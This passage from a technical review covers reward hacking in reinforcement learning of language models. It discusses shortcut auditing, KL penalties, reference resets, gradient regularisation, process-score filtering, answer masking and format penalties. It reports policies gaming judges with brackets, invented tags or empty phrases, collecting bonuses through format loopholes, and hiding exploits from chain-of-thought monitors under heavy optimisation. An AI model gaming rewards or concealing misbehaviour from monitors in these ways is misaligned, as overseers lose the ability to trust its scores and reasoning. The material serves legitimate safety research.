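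The auditor was a majority vote of three language models, none of which judged its own solutions. Specialists with doctorates had labelled 300 solutions, with one specialist per solution. The vote matched their labels 75.4% of the time, whereas calling every solution sound would have matched about 65%. It found 61% of the shortcuts the specialists had identified, but only 44% of those in chemistry, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

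Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the auditor missed more shortcuts than it falsely flagged in the labelled sample, where 35% of solutions were shortcuts. With the same error rates, the auditor would overcount shortcuts if their true share were below about 30%, as it may be for the strongest models. However, a correction they calculated for an earlier version of the auditor raised the estimates in all three subjects. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

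The researchers also told three of the models to name their method in advance, label each key step as derived or guessed, and give up if a key step was a guess. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. Correct answers reached without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3% of problems, so more than half of the drop in accuracy came from losing answers that had relied on shortcuts.

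Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on final answers teaches models to guess and check, because guessing earns more reward than giving up. They did not test this with a training run and do not claim that training is the cause. GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts with each release, while Claude Opus 4.8 took more than version 4.7. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a reward, because the developers changed many things between versions.

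### From exact matching to expert answers

Most of the training evidence on whether reasoning is detached from the answer comes from exact or rule-based scoring. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) is an exception. It trains a model to locate objects in images and, as in RLPR, rewards each reasoning trace with the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens given that trace.

| Study | Reward for the answer | Reward for the trace |
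|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | rule-based score | none at first, then CIR or SR |
| Mishra and colleagues | exact match | format only |
| *CLARity* | exact match | none at first, then consistency |
| Li and colleagues | agreement with human ratings | format only |
| *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* | overlap with the correct region | probability of the reference answer |

Findings about exact-match rewards partly extend to rewards based on expert answers. An overlap metric, an encoder, or a judge or critic that is given only the answer also doesn't directly penalise an unused or contradictory trace. The image-quality experiment supports this, since its reward measured closeness to human judgments and the trained models still came to depend less on their traces.

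These rates don't carry over to long written answers. The 29% mismatch came from a small model trained on a set in which every answer was A. Long expert answers also contain much of their own reasoning, so a policy could write a sound argument in the answer without using its reasoning trace. None of the training studies in the table used long written answers, so how often detachment occurs there is unknown.

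The inference fails in one respect for probability rewards, because they do depend on the trace. But RLPR and NOVER don't score the policy's own answer, so a good trace followed by a contradictory answer keeps its full reward. Scoring the probability of the policy's own answer instead would not help, because a trace that led confidently to a wrong answer would also earn a high reward.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* addresses this by multiplying the trace's score by a score for the policy's answer, which is positive when the answer is close enough to the correct region and negative when it isn't. A trace score of 0.9 and an answer score of 0.4 give 0.36. If the answer misses and scores −0.4, the same trace gives −0.36, while a trace that scored 0.2 gives only −0.08. The product therefore specifically penalises an answer that contradicts a good trace, which a sum of the two scores would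 not. But because a trace that supports the reference answer less is penalised less after a miss, a policy that misses most of the time could learn to write worse traces.

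## Experiments that vary the KL penalty

A developer who can't find every flaw in a reward can still limit how far training moves the policy by adding a KL penalty, which penalizes divergence from the initial policy. The penalty is useful as a safeguard only if it slows the learning of exploits more than the learning of improvements. If it slows both equally, stopping training earlier would work just as well and use less compute.

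### In the reward or in the loss

The penalty compares the probability that the policy gives each token it writes with the probability that the initial policy would have given it. The simplest estimate, called K1, adds up the log ratios over an output's tokens:

$$\mathrm{K1} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}$$

Developers can subtract beta times this sum from the reward. The policy usually receives its score only at the end of an output, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the penalty applies to each token. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), beta sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the initial policy.

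Developers can also add the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. K1 doesn't work there, because the initial policy's probabilities drop out of the gradient, as in the faulty implementation described earlier. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the remaining gradient averages zero over the policy's own outputs ($\sum \pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \sum \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$), so the penalty only adds noise. When K1 is part of the reward, its gradient is correct on average.

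GRPO, as DeepSeekMath defined it, puts the penalty in the loss but uses a different estimate. With $u = \pi_0(y_t)/\pi(y_t)$, each token costs

$$u - 1 - \log u$$

and the gradient is $(1-u)\,\nabla \log \pi$, which does pull the policy back. However, $1-u$ never exceeds 1, however improbable the token was at first, whereas the log ratio in K1 keeps growing. This makes GRPO's version weaker against rare exploits.

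The earlier exploit starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and earns 1 more than the honest answer. If it depends on a single token, a beta of 0.109 stops it at even odds when K1 is in the reward. With GRPO's penalty, $u$ at even odds is 0.0002 for the exploit's token and 2 for the honest one, so the penalty's net push is about 2 times beta, and beta must be 0.5 to balance the reward. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 at even odds, raises the required beta to 1.

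### Typical coefficients

Few runs use a beta anywhere near that high.

| Runs | Beta |
|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, short mathematics answers | 0.001 |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, main runs on long answers | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, scores from a judge | 0 by default, up to 0.1 in a sweep |
| Ackermann and colleagues, mathematics | 0.05 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries and instructions | 0.03 to 0.15 |

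These values aren't directly comparable because the runs scale their rewards differently. Ackermann and colleagues use a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the reward has little influence compared with the penalty when all the outputs in a group earn nearly the same reward.

Ackermann and colleagues cite two openly released models, GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3, that were trained to reason without the KL penalty, and a third, Kimi K2, whose developers kept it for stability. The argument for dropping the penalty is that a policy learning to reason may need to move far from its starting point, and that an accurate rule-based checker leaves less to exploit. Another argument, from He and colleagues, is that the divergence grows as the policy improves, until the penalty can outweigh the reward and learning slows. The penalty also requires running the initial policy on every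 output. These arguments are weaker when the reward comes from a judge or from similarity to an expert's answer, because a policy can exploit such rewards in more ways.

### Sweeps that found little protection

Liu and colleagues ran the most relevant sweep for judges. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy against their largest score-only judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. All five policies ended up exploiting the Qwen3 judge to a similar degree, as measured by the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b.

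The effect on the training reward is less clear. Liu and colleagues write that policies reached high rewards from the training judge when beta was larger than 0.01. A stronger penalty should make high rewards harder to reach, so "larger" may be a mistake for "smaller". If so, the stronger penalties limited the training reward without improving the answers. Otherwise, even a beta of 0.1 was too weak to prevent high training rewards.

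The sweep therefore shows that ordinary coefficients didn't help, but it doesn't rule out that others could. If the runs used GRPO's usual KL estimate, the one-token example suggests that even a coefficient of 0.1 was far too small to stop a rare exploit. A beta of 0.01 also failed to prevent the collapse into "Thought Process:" in the run described earlier.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar result for policies that search systems of rules for loopholes. A KL penalty and a reward for more varied outputs each changed the policies' behaviour only marginally. The policies kept adapting towards loopholes as long as the rules left some reward available.

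Under the log-probability reward, the models' reasoning traces had shrunk to a few tokens, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty would prevent this. Increasing beta kept the traces close to their original length for both models and both sets of long answers, but the policies predicted the reference answers less well as beta rose.

That drawback may have two causes. The initial policy's traces made the reference answers less likely, and the penalty kept later traces similar to those. The penalty may also have stopped the policy from adapting its answers to the experts' wording. The warm-started runs suggest that the second cause mattered, since those models kept traces of 100 to 200 tokens and still predicted the proofs as well as models trained with supervision did.

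### Runs in which the penalty helped

Ackermann and colleagues found a large benefit in one experiment with a judge. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge received the problem, the correct solution, and the policy's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also earned rewards for formatting. For comparison, they repeated the runs with a rule-based checker. The table shows true accuracy after training. The last column is for gradient regularisation, which is explained later.

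| Reward and policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, beta 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, policies learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%, compared with 55.5% with the penalty. The larger policy was trained only once per setting, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. The penalty raised the smaller policy's accuracy by 3.5 points, which is about the size of the variation between its three runs. With the rule-based checker, which is much harder to fool, the same penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points.

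Comparing against the 1.9% also overstates the penalty's benefit, because that is the unpenalised policy's accuracy at the end of training. The policy had 37.5% accuracy before training and may have exceeded that at some checkpoint during the unpenalised run. The penalty's advantage over the best policy available without it was therefore at most 18 points.

Several differences might explain why the penalty helped here but not in Liu and colleagues' sweep. Strings of brackets and new tags are very improbable under the initial policy, so producing them greatly increases the KL divergence. The reward wasn't divided by the standard deviation, and the judge had the correct solution, so an honest answer could also get a high score. If honest answers score nearly as high as the exploit, a small penalty is enough to bring the exploit's total reward below theirs.

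### Early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their experiments with a gold reward model and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's divergence from the initial policy. An unpenalised run had the same gold score as a penalised run at the same divergence, but it kept diverging after the penalised run had stopped. They likened the penalty's effect on the gold score to early stopping and set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

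At the same divergence, however, the penalised policies earned a higher proxy reward, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) infers that a penalised run learns a different policy from an early-stopped one, even though it gains no more true reward. PPO, the algorithm used in those runs, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

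Later evidence suggests that the two are not always equivalent. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and tuned the strength of each method. They then used GPT-4.1-Nano to compare the policies' answers with reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
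|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| early stopping and KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| early stopping and gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added 4 to 9 points to the result of early stopping alone. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect its biases. Results also varied a lot across repeats of the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which the penalised policies won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons.

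Early stopping is difficult in practice because the developer must know when to stop. A divergence threshold doesn't require a judge, but the right threshold depends on the task and the proxy. Stopping early would have avoided the invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' study, which appeared only after 700 to 1,000 steps, but it would have done little to keep the traces in the proof runs from shrinking, because that happened near the start of training.

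### Why the basis of comparison matters

Most sweeps compare policies after the same number of training steps, so a penalty can look like a safeguard simply because the penalised policy has changed less. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the common practice of comparing methods at equal divergence instead, where the better method is the one that earns more reward. This corrects for how quickly each policy changes, but it is informative about exploitation only if the comparison uses the true reward. Gao and colleagues' penalised policies would have looked better than the unpenalised ones if compared by proxy reward at equal divergence, although the two had the same gold scores.

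Comparing policies at equal proxy reward can give yet another result. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalised policy needed less divergence to earn a given proxy reward. Whether this helped depended on which side of the gold score's peak the policies were on. The table applies their fitted curve to invented divergences, using the values from the earlier illustration, which put the peak at 106 nats. The two policies in each row have the same proxy reward.

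| Stage | Penalised policy: divergence | Gold score | Unpenalised policy: divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the peak | 25 | 2.59 | 49 | 2.91 |
| after the peak | 225 | 2.81 | 400 | 2.03 |

Until the gold score peaks, the unpenalised policy is better because its extra movement still brings real improvement. After that, the extra movement is mostly exploitation, and the penalised policy is better. Both policies lie on the same curve of gold score against divergence, so a developer could have obtained either gold score by stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment. To improve on early stopping, a method has to raise the curve.

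### Resetting the initial policy

One method that appears to do so is the reference reset. The training program replaces the stored copy of the initial policy with the current policy every few hundred steps, so the penalty limits movement from a recent version and not from the original one. ("Reference" here means the stored copy, not the reference answer.)

In theory, resets should make no difference to where training ends up. Each stage multiplies an output's probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, so after $k$ completed stages the optimal policy is

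$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\tilde r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of beta divided by $k$. Five stages at 0.3 are equivalent to one run at 0.06. Resets therefore offer no lasting barrier to an exploit. At a beta of 0.3, each stage multiplies the odds of an exploit with a reward advantage of 1 by 28, so one that starts at 1 to 10,000 becomes more common than the honest answer after three stages.

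Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to measure quality. By step 1,200, a run with resets and a beta of 0.3 had about the same proxy reward as a run without resets at 0.06, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold score. Resets also gave higher gold scores at equal divergence than any fixed beta the researchers tried. With resets, summaries by the 1-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an older family of openly released models, beat the human ones in 78.1% of comparisons, up from 62.2% without resets. Resets raised the win rates of two of the three other models by 8 and 16 points and made no real difference to the third.

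The same group also tried gradually lowering beta while keeping the original initial policy. This did better than a constant beta but worse than resets, which ruled out the simpler explanation that resets work only by stopping the penalty from outweighing the reward.

They attribute this to each stage ending in a flatter region of the reward, where the reward model is more accurate. After a reset, the gradient was large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient and the reward model's errors on the policy's current outputs both shrank. Resetting every 400 steps gave better results than resetting more often but took much more compute, so the main runs reset every 200 steps. These results concern a learned reward model and short summaries, and this report covers no comparable test for a judge with reference answers.

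He et al. combine resets with a more selective penalty for image generators. They measure each image's uncertainty as the share of the batch it outranks under the proxy reward, minus the average share it outranks under two other reward models. An image that outranks 95% of the batch under the proxy but an average of 40% under the others has an uncertainty of 0.55. In their experiments, penalising only the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch, prevented exploitation while leaving the other images free to change. A second judge could be used in the same way for text, but it would miss exploits that fool both judges.

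### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation does not use the initial policy. It penalises the squared length of the gradient, which steers training away from the sharp maxima where Ackermann and colleagues expect to find exploits. At each step, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same outputs. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to reduce the gradient's length. This takes one extra forward and backward pass through the model. In a mathematics run, it raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the outputs.

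With the GSM8K judge, gradient regularisation gave higher accuracy than the KL penalty for both policies (67.8% against 55.5%, and 41.0% against 24.2%). It also reduced a milder problem with the rule-based reward. Without regularisation, the smaller policy concentrated on the formatting rewards, which are easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. Gradient regularisation made it follow the format slightly less well but answer more questions correctly.

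The comparison between gradient regularisation and the KL penalty has some gaps. For mathematics, Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either method, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and only one for the KL penalty. On the summarisation task, gradient regularisation reached at most 58.4% in single-run ablations, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. Those ablations were not designed to compare methods and may have differed in other ways, but they make it doubtful that gradient regularisation is always better.

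Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a wrong answer may lie on a flat maximum and that their method could then make exploitation worse, though they did not see this happen. The risk is plausible with a lenient judge. Several of the judges tested earlier accepted a colon, a blank space and "Solution", and when many different empty answers receive full reward, a small change in the policy may not change the reward much.

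### Effects on each symptom

A KL penalty is most effective against behaviour that the initial policy almost never shows. The next table estimates the penalty for four habits, assuming K1 in the reward, a beta of 0.04, and a policy that always shows the habit. The initial frequencies are invented.

| Habit | Initial policy | Divergence in nats | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing one empty phrase | 1 output in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.37 |
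| adding 20 sentences | stops after 10% of sentences | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| adding a stock disclaimer | 1 answer in 4 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| choosing option A | 1 answer in 4 | 1.4 | 0.06 |

For a lenient judge, the evidence is mixed, as these penalties suggest. A policy that answers 20% of questions correctly would still gain by switching to an empty phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time, because the gain of 0.7 exceeds the penalty of 0.37. A stronger penalty or a smaller gain would change the result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters among the signs of overoptimisation. The penalty should work best against these, and the brackets and tags on GSM8K are the clearest example.

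Padding and changes of format incur a much smaller KL penalty, because the added sentences can be ones the initial policy might well have written. Copied phrasing and hedging probably incur little penalty too, since an expert's turns of phrase and a list of alternatives are both ordinary text. None of these sweeps measured length, markup, copied phrasing or hedging separately, so there is no direct evidence that a penalty controls them.

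Kwiatkowski and colleagues provide direct evidence that, for skipped reasoning, a stronger penalty keeps the trace but lowers the reward the trace was supposed to raise. No sweep tested detachment. The penalty has no term for whether the answer follows from the trace, and always choosing A adds so little KL divergence that a typical beta would hardly discourage it.

A KL penalty can also protect abilities that the training task doesn't use. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that larger ones reduced the loss of abilities the model had before training. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after training preserved more of those abilities than the penalty did, for the same gain in reward.

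## Experiments that change what is scored

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards an exploit. Developers can also change what training reinforces by choosing whether the scorer reads the answer, the reasoning trace or both, and by leaving some outputs or tokens out of the update.

### Answer, trace or both

Answer-only scoring keeps persuasive reasoning away from the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how such reasoning affects judges by rewriting the agents' reasoning in 800 records of software agents working on web tasks, leaving their actions and observations unchanged. This raised the judges' false positive rates by up to 90%, and invented claims of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. Different prompts and more computation for the judge reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers wrote the misleading reasoning themselves, so the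 test doesn't show that a policy would learn to write it in training.

Hiding the trace has a cost, which Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express in a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the share of traces with valid reasoning and $\varepsilon$ the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the right answer. If valid reasoning always reaches the right answer, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \alpha + \varepsilon\,(1-\alpha)$$

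The second term is the reward for correct answers reached by luck. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, about 3% of the rewarded outputs contain flawed reasoning. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, as when guessing among four options, the share is 14%. In one example, a model has to work out the fewest weighings needed to find a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It starts by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine, but its answer of two weighings is correct. In 2,000 samples from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, Claude classified the reasoning behind 26% of the correct answers as flawed.

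A clean test of answer-only scoring would be to train the same policy twice against the same judge, once with the trace visible to the judge and once with it hidden. None of the judge and critic studies described so far did this. Cai and colleagues showed their critic only the answers and didn't try including the traces. Fanconi and colleagues' critic did read the traces, and it worked much better when its training labels also depended on the final answer. That result is evidence against scoring the trace alone, but it doesn't show whether the critic would have done better without the trace.

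Some evidence from much larger models comes from an accident at OpenAI. During parts of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the language models that scored the outputs could also read the reasoning traces. OpenAI's analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the trace, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed and added that Anthropic had made the same mistake.

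An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, deliberately based part of the reward on a monitor that reads the reasoning trace. Light optimisation produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With heavy optimisation, the agents still exploited their tasks at a significant rate, but their traces no longer revealed it. A short training run with a visible trace could therefore look safe even if a longer run would not be.

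### Adding a score for reasoning, or filtering by it

Ren and colleagues, who audited correct answers reached by search and guesswork, recommend penalising the process during training as well as the outcome. The simplest way is to add a score for the reasoning to the reward for the answer. Ye, Yu and colleagues tested this with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. They averaged the step scores, multiplied the average by 0.8, and added the result to the reward for a correct final answer.

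They compared this sum with PROF, which uses the same step scores to filter outputs. PROF samples more outputs than it trains on and separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. Among the outputs with right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. It selects outputs with wrong answers either at random or by step score, and keeps the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible. The reward still depends only on the answer, so a wrong answer never gets any reward for plausible steps.

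The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Answer only | Step scores added | PROF, right answers filtered | PROF, both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the reward made all three models less accurate than training on the answer reward alone did. The policy learned to write long outputs full of repetitive steps, and its outputs lost nearly all their variety. Averaging the step scores doesn't prevent this padding. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the average is 0.78. Adding six trivial steps that score 0.95 each raises it to 0.88 without fixing the weak one.

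A score for reasoning can also make outputs too short. *CLARity* normally applies its judge of the reasoning only in the second stage of training. When the researchers applied it throughout training, responses became much shorter and the reasoning more superficial, even for questions that needed a lot of analysis. They suspect the policy learned that the judge gave simpler reasoning higher scores.

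PROF targets correct answers reached through unsound reasoning. Discarding outputs at random did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so the step scores contributed to PROF's improvement. PROF also worked with a weaker process model of 1.5 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached 51.0% when PROF filtered only the correct answers, compared with 47.5% when the weaker model's scores were added to the reward. PROF needs extra compute to sample and score the outputs it discards, but Ye, Yu and colleagues report that it beats GRPO by almost two points when both use the same amount of compute.

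The filter is fairly crude. When it discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct answers in the 2,000 samples, it removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, whereas a random filter would have removed 50%. This reduced the share of flawed reasoning among the remaining correct answers from 26% to about 18%. The filter also discarded about 44% of the sound solutions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of the trained PROF policy's correct answers and 8% of the trained GRPO policy's. If these audits are comparable with the earlier one, most of the improvement from 26% came from rewarding the answer alone. A second measure showed a larger difference between the policies. The researchers sampled eight continuations from each step of a correct solution and counted how many reached the right answer. The rate was higher for PROF on all five benchmarks, by 9.2% to 37.4%. This measures whether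 a step leads towards the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is valid.

Ye, Yu and colleagues report no new exploit, and the PROF policy's outputs grew longer in a controlled way. But training still favours traces that the process model scores highly, so the process model's mistakes can affect what the policy learns. Ye, Yu and colleagues warn that the filter could amplify a process model's bias towards certain styles of reasoning. The filter also marks down solutions with only one step or too many, and it counts steps by line breaks, which a policy can change without changing the argument.

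The main obstacle outside mathematics is the process model. The researchers used one trained on mathematical reasoning, but filtering both groups lowered Llama's accuracy below that of the answer-only run, which suggests that even in mathematics it matters which policy the process model scores. In law or medicine, the step scores would probably have to come from a judge that reads the trace, which would again expose it to persuasive reasoning.

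### Leaving the answer out of the update

A developer can also score the answer but update only the reasoning. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Don't Peek at the Answer* for training without reference answers. A common reward in this setting is majority voting, which rewards an output if its final answer is the most common one in its group. The policy can earn full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong, and in long runs it converged on a single answer across whole batches of different questions.

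OM-GRPO masks the tokens inside the box that holds the final answer, so that only the other tokens contribute to the update. An output's reward is the share of votes that match its answer, plus a reward for putting an answer in the box. To get more votes with little extra compute, the model also compares pairs of traces from the group and gives a short answer after each comparison.

The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks. The last column gives the scores from ordinary training with the correct answers, as an upper reference point.

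| Model | Majority voting | OM-GRPO without mask | OM-GRPO | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The mask adds only 0.5 to 1.1 points here, but the comparison probably understates its effect. For baselines that collapsed late in training, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which a developer without correct answers couldn't have chosen. When they extended training to ten passes through the data, OM-GRPO remained stable, but it collapsed when they removed the mask.

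They also tried reducing the weight of the answer tokens in the update instead of removing them. At a quarter of the normal weight, training stayed stable. At half weight, accuracy gradually declined, and at three-quarters it collapsed quickly. Under majority voting, the policy diverged sharply from the initial policy on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. Both results support the explanation that the policy was learning the popular answer directly.

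Adding more votes did not solve the problem. Sampling 64 outputs per question instead of 16, without the pairwise comparisons, took more than three times as long and gave slightly lower scores. Extra votes can strengthen the majority for a wrong answer. In the same setting, training with rewards from a process model also collapsed quickly, so scoring the reasoning did not remove the need for the mask.

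The mask covers only the boxed answer. A trace usually states the same answer just before the box, where training can still reinforce it, so a policy could learn to write a popular number there and then copy it into the box. Ye, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that the collapse had moved into the reasoning and found none, although the models in their main experiments had at most 7 billion parameters.

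The runs with correct answers updated every token and did not collapse, because a single stock answer gets little reward when the score is accurate. These results therefore don't show that a reward based on reference answers needs the mask. The mask could be more useful with a lenient judge that accepts the same phrase for every question, but none of the studies above tested this. The mask might also help RLPR and NOVER, which reinforce the policy's own answer without scoring it.

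A more basic limitation is that masking a long answer would leave its wording untrained, except where changes to the reasoning happen to improve it. This matters little for a number, which is easy to write once the model has worked it out, but much of the quality of a legal opinion or a poem is in its wording.

### Penalties for early answers and misplaced text

A developer can directly penalise a policy for skipping its reasoning or writing it in the wrong place. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) does this for multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The models had to put their reasoning between one pair of tags and the letter of their answer between another. In one response, the reasoning was a single sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. In another, the model reasoned step by step outside the tags.

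Their composite reward is

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{outside}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The penalty for early answers uses an encoder to compare the whole reasoning block with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. The other penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning tag.

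A correct answer with a similarity of 0.8 would still earn 0.6, more than a wrong answer with careful reasoning would. The penalty therefore discourages revealing the answer only if the policy can be about as accurate without doing so.

The experiment used two 3-billion-parameter models, trained on 1,000 exam questions and tested on 200 questions from the same exams and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The violation rate is the share of responses with either fault.

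| Model and questions | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical exams | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro health | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, medical exams | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro health | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |

Violations fell clearly for Qwen on both sets. For Llama, the small improvement on the exams could be due to chance, and on the other questions accuracy fell and violations rose. Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the wider knowledge that those questions require, which might explain the drop in accuracy but not the rise in violations.

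The violation rate is also a weak test because it uses the same detectors as the penalties. A policy that learned to avoid the detectors without reasoning any better would get a perfect score. For example, it could state the answer first and then add enough medical text to make the block less like the stock phrases. The second detector counts only words before the reasoning tag, so it would miss text after the tag. Tarek and Beheshti report neither exploit, but their measurements would not have revealed either.

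There is hardly any evidence about the penalty for early answers. In a separate comparison, the penalties reduced total violations from 13% to 2%, but early answers appeared in at most 1% of responses even without the penalties. Nearly all of the reduction came from less text outside the tags.

Human ratings don't settle the matter either. Fifteen people compared the penalised Llama model's responses with the original model's, not with those of a model trained without the penalties. According to the paper, they chose the penalised model's response more than five times as often as the original's, with a chi-square value of 13.36 for 150 judgments in four categories. A preference that strong would give a value of at least 27, so the published figures can't all be right.

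### Limits on length and format

Length affects training in several places, and controlling for it in one may not control for it in the others. Averaging a score over tokens or steps removes the direct effect of length, but a policy can still raise the average by including easy material, as policies did in the runs with added step scores.

Some versions of GRPO also normalise each output's update by dividing it by the output's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as strongly as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Cai and colleagues removed this division.

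They also excluded from the update any policy or critic output that exceeded a length limit. This prevents overlong outputs from reinforcing padding and avoids penalising the policy for sound reasoning that exceeded the limit. But it doesn't teach the policy to write less, because excluded outputs have no effect on training. On DeepMath, response length and the validation reward rose together without a collapse. Their ablations did not test either length control, so it is unknown how much the controls contributed to that stability.

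A length penalty pushes the policy to write less, which can affect useful reasoning too. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists such penalties among the reasons to expect traces to become harder to monitor, because the penalties reward compression. A minimum length pushes the other way, but in the proof runs it produced longer traces and worse predictions.

Format gates withhold reward from outputs that break a required layout. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses one while training a policy to write plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, as material for training other models. If a program can't find the answer, the output might count as wrong, so the policy could earn reward by breaking the layout. To prevent this, the researchers give a format score only to outputs that pass both a set of rules and a judge. When the reward is for matching a reference answer, an unreadable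 output normally earns nothing, so the policy has less incentive to break the layout. That incentive could return if the system passes unreadable outputs to a lenient judge.

A reward that depends on format can also create an exploit. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) studies models that can either reason first or answer directly. In one version of the reward, a direct answer earned 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, while an answer after reasoning earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If a policy is right 50% of the time without reasoning and 80% of the time with it, a direct answer earns 0.5 on average and a reasoned one earns 0.8. But the policy can earn an average of 1.4 by reasoning inside a response that the program classifies as direct.

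The model got a bonus for skipping its reasoning, but whether a response counted as direct depended on its form, so the model could write out its reasoning and still get the bonus. The training runs followed this incentive, and after a certain point the responses classified as direct became much longer. The model's token use on AIME competition problems did not fall as intended.

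## Detecting exploitation when no correct score exists

Safeguards make an exploit less likely, but a developer still needs to know whether one has appeared. In law or medicine, no program computes the true score, but the developer does have the training record, which consists of the prompts, the outputs, the rewards and everything the training program computes from them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even a complete training record is not enough on its own to determine whether an exploit has appeared.

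### One record, several truths

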